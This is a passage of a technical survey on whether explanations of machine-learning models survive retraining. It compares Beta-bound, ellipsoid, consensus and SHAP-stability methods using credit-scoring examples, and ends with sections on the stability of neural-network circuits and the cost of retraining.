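The bank can calculate D only after the update, when it could instead run the applicant's counterfactual through the new model. The bound is useful before the update if the bank commits to keeping D below some limit. PSCE is therefore an alternative to a Beta bound for a bank that already uses a Bayesian network and updates it in small, controlled steps, but it does not cover retraining from scratch.

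### Models that fit the data almost equally well

*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) defines the possible future models by how well they fit the training data. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose average training loss is within ε of the lowest achievable. A bank could reasonably deploy any of these models.

For a linear model, the score is θ·x, where θ is the list of weights. Near the best weights θ̂, the loss rises roughly like a bowl, so the set of nearly optimal weights is approximately an ellipsoid. Its shape depends on the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives x is

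θ̂·x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

The counterfactual passes if this is at least the approval threshold. The square root is large when x depends on weights that the data determine poorly.

For example, take two features whose best weights are both 1, with ε = 0.02 and a threshold of 0. The loss rises steeply as the first weight moves away from 1 (curvature 1) and gently as the second does (curvature 0.01). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 under the current model. Over the allowed weights, their lowest scores are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 2 = −1, so only the first point stays above the threshold. A bank should therefore advise this applicant to improve the first feature.

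The formula makes ElliCE fast. In one comparison on consumer credit data, it took 1.8 seconds, while the interval method took 242. Its guarantee, like an interval certificate, holds for every point at once, so searching over points does not weaken it.

Choosing ε is the difficult part. Large-sample theory helps if the logistic regression describes the population well. With nine parameters and 400 records, about 95% of bootstrap refits should have a loss within 0.021 of the minimum, which places them in an ellipsoid around the original model. Advice that works under every model in this ellipsoid has a survival probability of about 99.998%, because it fails only if a refit moves more than 4.1 standard deviations in one particular direction. For a single piece of advice chosen beforehand, an ε of 0.0034 would be enough for 95%. The applicant must change more to satisfy the larger ellipsoid because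 it protects all possible advice at once.

For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues freeze every layer except the last and apply the same formula to the last layer's weights. The guarantee then doesn't cover updates that change the earlier layers, such as retraining with a new seed. Even for a logistic regression, it covers the ellipsoid rather than the exact Rashomon set. ElliCE is a good alternative to a Beta bound for linear models, particularly if the bank wants to search freely and would otherwise need a second ensemble. For neural networks, it suits updates that retrain only the last layer.

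### Average scores and agreement between models

CROCE, the method of Kostrzewa and colleagues, trains a normalizing flow on the average scores of 40 bootstrap models. A normalizing flow is a generative model that can calculate how densely the data lie around any point. This one takes the average score, or consensus, as an extra input, so it learns where records with a consensus of, say, 0.9 tend to be.

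The user sets a minimum consensus. The search looks for a small change that moves the applicant to a point typical of records at or above that level. To count as typical, the point must have at least the median density of the training data. A bank can change the minimum without retraining anything.

The search relies on the flow alone. If the flow is inaccurate, the point may have a lower consensus than the user asked for, or the bank's current model may even reject it.

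The average score also differs from the share of models that approve, and it can even rank two pieces of advice in the wrong order:

| | Scores from the 40 models | Average score | Models that approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | All 0.65 | 0.65 | 40 of 40 |
| Advice B | 30 at 0.98, 10 at 0.20 | 0.785 | 30 of 40 |

With a minimum consensus of 0.7, B qualifies and A does not, although every model approves A and a quarter of them reject B.

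A high average does guarantee some agreement. Suppose that a share q of the models approve. Their scores are at most 1, and the others' scores are below 0.5, so the average is at most q + 0.5(1 − q). Rearranging this shows that an average of s requires

q ≥ 2s − 1.

An average of 0.9 therefore means that at least 80% of the models approve. Guaranteeing 90% requires an average of 0.95, and an average of 0.5 guarantees nothing. The same formula applies to the PSCE bound. If the average probability after an update is at least 0.972, at least 94.4% of the networks in the new distribution approve.

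CROCE suits a bank that wants realistic advice for many applicants and can train the flow once. It works better alongside the Beta calculation than as a replacement for it. The bank can generate a counterfactual with CROCE and then count approvals in a fresh ensemble, which gives a valid bound regardless of the flow's quality.

### Comparing the assumptions

A Beta bound is still the natural choice when the bank retrains from scratch, can imitate that process, and can carry out several dozen training runs. It works for any classifier and doesn't assume a limit on how far the parameters move. The other methods are preferable when their narrower assumptions describe the bank's updates better, or when retraining isn't feasible.

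| Method | What is random | What it assumes | Models that qualify | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaRCE | The retraining | The next model comes from the same distribution as the ensemble, and the advice was fixed before the test | Any classifier the bank can retrain | A lower bound on the survival probability, at a chosen confidence |
| Forest votes | The training of each tree | The training data stay the same | Forests and other ensembles of independently trained voters | Approximate survival probability; a formal guarantee only for convex voters |
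| APΔS | Changes to the parameters | Each parameter moves at random by at most r | Neural networks with a fixed architecture | At least a share R of the networks in the range approve, at a chosen confidence |
| Interval certificates | Nothing | No parameter moves by more than r | Networks and linear models that a mixed-integer solver can handle | Every model in the range approves |
| Stability | The new model's scores, and the points sampled around x | Scores stay the same on average and vary little near the data | Differentiable models, such as neural networks | High survival probability if stability is high; the practical version has no proof |
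| PSCE | The parameters of a Bayesian network | The KL divergence of the update stays below a known limit | Bayesian networks and approximations to them | A lower bound on the average predicted probability |
| ElliCE | Nothing | The next model lies in an ellipsoid around the best one | Linear models, or the last layer of a network | Every model in the ellipsoid approves |
| CROCE | The retraining | The ensemble represents future models, and the flow is accurate | Any classifier that outputs probabilities | No formal guarantee |

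## Can the estimate be used for explanations other than counterfactuals?

The Beta calculation works for any explanation, provided that someone decides beforehand what counts as survival and can check it on each retrained model. For a counterfactual, the test is whether the retrained model still gives it the intended label. Most other explanations have no such definite test, so their survival probability depends heavily on the criterion the bank picks. No published study appears to have put a Beta bound on the survival of a feature attribution, a rule or a neural-network circuit under retraining, although some report the kind of counts needed to calculate one.

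### Turning an explanation into a yes-or-no question

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on a decision. The most common are SHAP values, which divide among the features the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that her income lowered her score by 0.21, her existing debt by 0.12 and her short credit history by 0.09. A retrained model will almost never reproduce those numbers exactly, so the bank could count the explanation as surviving if income still lowers her score, or if the same three features still lower it most.

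Rules also need a criterion for survival, because a retrained decision tree is unlikely to contain exactly the old rule "reject if income is below £40,000 and debt is above £10,000". The bank can take a fixed set of applicants covered by the old rule and check whether the new model rejects at least 95% of them. This gives a yes or no result for each retrained model. The 95% is part of the criterion and is separate from the confidence α.

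Once the criterion is fixed, the Beta update works as it does for a counterfactual. If the bank tries ten criteria on the ensemble and reports the one that passes, it creates the same selection problem as searching for a counterfactual does.

### Four criteria applied to the same 40 models

The counts in this example are invented. The bank retrains its model 40 times. All 40 models still reject the applicant, and the bank computes her attributions under each one.

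| Criterion | Models that meet it | Posterior | Posterior mean | Lower bound (α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income still lowers her score | 40 of 40 | Beta(40.5, 0.5) | 0.988 | 0.953 |
| Income is still in the top three | 39 of 40 | Beta(39.5, 1.5) | 0.963 | 0.906 |
| The top three are the same, in any order | 26 of 40 | Beta(26.5, 14.5) | 0.646 | 0.52 |
| The top three are the same, in the same order | 15 of 40 | Beta(15.5, 25.5) | 0.378 | 0.26 |

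At a required level of 0.9, the explanation passes under the two loose criteria and fails badly under the two strict ones. If a fourth feature, loan size, lowered her score by 0.08, almost as much as credit history did, small changes to the model would swap the order of the two features. Every swap would count as a failure under the strict criteria, even though the applicant would hardly care.

The criteria also differ in how easily an explanation could meet them by chance. A random score has the right sign half the time. A random ranking of 20 features puts income in the top three 15% of the time, and reproduces a particular top three once in 1,140 tries. So a survival probability of 0.6 is poor for a sign but impressive for a whole top three.

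The bank also has to decide how to count retrained models that approve her. Suppose five of the 40 do, and 26 of the other 35 keep the same top three. Counting the approvals as failures gives a posterior mean of 0.65. Leaving them out gives 0.74, but this is the probability that the explanation survives given that she is still rejected.

Survival is also less clearly desirable for an attribution than for a counterfactual. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a test that replaces a trained image network with a randomly initialised one and checks whether the attributions change. Some methods always fail this test. An attribution that ignores the model would survive every retraining and get an excellent Beta bound, so the bank should first check that its attributions depend on the model.

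### Attributions across retrained models

Feature rankings can change drastically between models trained on the same population. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives an example from the Framingham heart data, where the two blood pressure readings were the most important predictors in one member of an ensemble but ranked at the bottom in some others.

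Correlated features are a common cause, because a model can rely on either of two features that carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data and ranked the 30 features by average SHAP value. For 37% of the 435 pairs of features, the order flipped more than 10% of the time. Each model had its own split into training and test data, which raised this figure; with a fixed split, it was 23%. Two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time.

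But correlated features don't always have unstable rankings. On 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features and no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. In their survey of 77 public data sets, with 20 models each, 68% of the data sets had at least one correlated pair whose ranking flipped more than 10% of the time.

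The simulated loan decisions come closest to the bank's problem, because they concern individual applicants. The simulation had 10,000 applications, five correlated income features and 25 models. The top reason for rejection depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, and the top two reasons were unstable for 71.8%.

The study doesn't calculate a Beta lower bound, but one can be calculated from its figures. If the other 56.8% of applicants got the same top reason from all 25 models, each has a lower bound of 0.927. Only 28.2% reach that bound for the top two reasons, so requiring two reasons instead of one roughly halves the number of applicants whose explanation passes at a required level of 0.9. The 43.2% includes applicants for whom only one model gave a different top reason, so it is not a failure rate.

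The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings on 24 data sets, using only pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Rankings disagreed most between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. A bank that might switch from one type to another should therefore include both among its admissible models.

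Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness in neural network training. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. They compared the most important features between networks of similar accuracy that predicted the same class. On the three tabular data sets, varying the initial weights generally reduced the overlap in important features most. On the two image data sets, the sources differed less in their effect.

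Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature appears among the top k. This is a survival count, so a bank could put a Beta distribution on it with one line of code. The overlap between pairs of retrained models is a different quantity. If a feature is in the top three in 90% of models, two random models agree on whether it belongs there only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Statisticians have also used a Beta distribution in variable selection. In *Stability Selection* (2008), Meinshausen and Bühlmann combined variable selection methods with repeated subsampling of the data. *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024) treats the number of times a variable is selected as binomial and puts a Beta distribution on its selection probability. The arithmetic is the same as BetaRCE's, but the aim is to choose which variables belong in a model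 rather than to predict whether an explanation of a deployed model will last.

### Noise from the explanation method

An attribution can change even if the model doesn't. Many programs estimate SHAP values by random sampling, so two runs on the same model and input can give different scores, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out. In the experiments of *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), a statistical test with an error level of 5% could not confirm which feature ranked first for over 25% of inputs.

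If the bank ignores this noise, it will blame retraining for failures that the explanation program caused. Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 retrained neural networks. When they explained a single network 20 times with different random samples, 11% were unstable, and larger samples reduced this to 4%. Retraining therefore caused most of the instability in their experiment. Before training an ensemble, a bank can explain its current model repeatedly in the same way, and draw more samples if the noise is large.

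### Graded measures of agreement

A yes-or-no criterion does not distinguish a ranking that narrowly fails from one that is completely reversed. Rank correlation does, with scores from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, but it weights all ranks equally. With ten features, swapping the top two leaves the correlation at 0.99, although the main reason given to the applicant has changed. Reversing the bottom five lowers it to 0.76, although those features may not matter to anyone.

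With a graded measure, the bank gets 40 scores instead of a count, and the bootstrap distribution of those scores replaces the Beta distribution. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this for attribution scores. They refit the model on bootstrap samples, compute each feature's total SHAP value every time, and estimate the distribution of that total. If the distribution is roughly normal, its mean and standard deviation are enough to describe it, and a few refits can replace hundreds.

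They tested this on simulated data with ten informative features among 1,000. With either ten or 1,000 refits, eight of the informative features ranked in the top 12, compared with four in a single run. Their proof of normality assumes that a feature's scores for different people vary independently. This is doubtful, because the same retrained model produces all of them, but the simulated distributions did look close to normal.

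Ten refits are too few to detect rare failures. One informative feature had no influence in 7.2% of the 1,000 refits but had some influence in all ten of the smaller set. The Beta calculation handles this better because its lower bound for ten successes out of ten is only 0.83.

The bank can also get a guarantee from graded scores without choosing a threshold in advance. Suppose the lowest of its 40 rank correlations is 0.48. The share of all retrained models that score above the lowest of k observed scores follows a Beta(k, 1) distribution, for the same reason as in the search along one line. With 40 models, the bank can be 95% confident that at least 92.8% of retrained models would score above 0.48.

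Intervals for ranks are easier to explain to an applicant than correlations. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) calculates such intervals from ten and from 40 trained models. They estimate a feature's true rank in overall importance, so they narrow as the number of models grows. They don't predict the feature's rank in the next model, which would keep varying however many models the bank trained.

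In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining. They keep a tree's splits fixed and calculate the interval each SHAP value could fall in if a few records with unknown outcomes joined the training data. For example, if 20 of the 60 records in a leaf repaid, one more record would change the leaf's output from 20/60 to either 20/61 or 21/61. If the whole interval for income is below zero, income's SHAP value stays negative after any such addition. The method takes little computation, but it doesn't cover retraining that changes the splits.

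### Circuits and the data used to find them

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces it. To find one, they run the model on many prompts and measure how much each connection affects the output. A different set of prompts can therefore give a different circuit for the same model.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are by resampling the prompts 100 times for three language models and three tasks. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a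 circuit stable, and regard the resampled circuits as a first approximation to a distribution over circuits.

The bootstrap produced 100 circuits without retraining a model. If a connection appears in 90 of them, a Beta distribution based on that count describes the chance of finding the connection again with new prompts, not the chance that it would exist in a retrained model.

Some of the variation comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that after a change to how the search scores connections, the overlap between resampled circuits rose or stayed about the same. It also reports that differently worded prompts for the same task can activate different circuits, so a survival criterion for a circuit should specify the prompt wording.

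The measure of agreement matters here too. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares circuits in the language model Gemma-2-2B that were derived from two samples of examples. The circuits' connections had a Jaccard index of only 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors built from the circuits to steer the model's behaviour were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97.

Another complication is that some tools for finding internal features are themselves neural networks. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of features from a model's internal activity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that when the autoencoder was trained with a different seed, 91.8% of features had a match in the second dictionary at a dictionary size of 512, but only 54.5% did at 32,768. These percentages measure the stability of the dictionary, not of the model under study.

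### Circuits in retrained models

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) did retrain its models. It studied induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. After seeing "a b c", for example, the model predicts "c" the next time "b" appears. The study trained three models that started from the same random weights in the main body but differed in their word embeddings, data order and tokenizer. All three learned to continue repeated patterns, but no two used any of the same heads, so the Jaccard index was 0.00.

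The explanation never survived under the criterion "the same heads do it" and always survived under "some heads do it". Three models are far too few for a useful bound in either case. If one model supplies the explanation and the other two test it, two successes out of two give a lower bound of 0.43.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which a finding about one model might carry over to another. In both models, a component could do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to the same structure in the weights. Each could become a survival criterion once someone specifies how close the match has to be.

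Researchers already use informal counting rules. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, keeps only components that appear in at least four of five circuits found with different random seeds. In the model ESM-3, 149 of 180 attention heads met this standard, but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did. Four appearances out of five give a Jeffreys lower bound of about 0.44, so the rule is a reasonable filter, but meeting it is weak evidence for any one component.

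### The cost of retraining large models

Training a proper ensemble is practical for small language models. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of text in about 40 minutes, using one graphics processor. At that rate, 32 runs would take a little over 21 hours.

The compute needed for retraining rises quickly with model size. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 extra training runs that brought the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. If one of the ten supplies the explanation, nine remain to test it. Even if all nine agree, that is enough to certify a survival probability of 0.8 with the Jeffreys prior, but not 0.9. Training the largest commercial models dozens of times just to test an explanation is infeasible.

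Randomly changing the weights takes much less compute than repeated fine-tuning but can be misleading. Caraker and colleagues compared the two approaches on DistilBERT, a small language model, by ranking neighbouring words by how much attention the model gave them. They found that 88% of word pairs were unstable under random changes to the attention weights, compared with 14.5% across five separate fine-tuning runs. The random changes were much larger than those from fine-tuning, so an ensemble built from them would have greatly underestimated survival.

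A company that keeps a large base model fixed and periodically fine-tunes it on new data could save compute by repeating only the fine-tuning 30 or 40 times, rather than retraining the whole model each time. The Beta bound would then apply to the next fine-tuned version, but not to a new base model.
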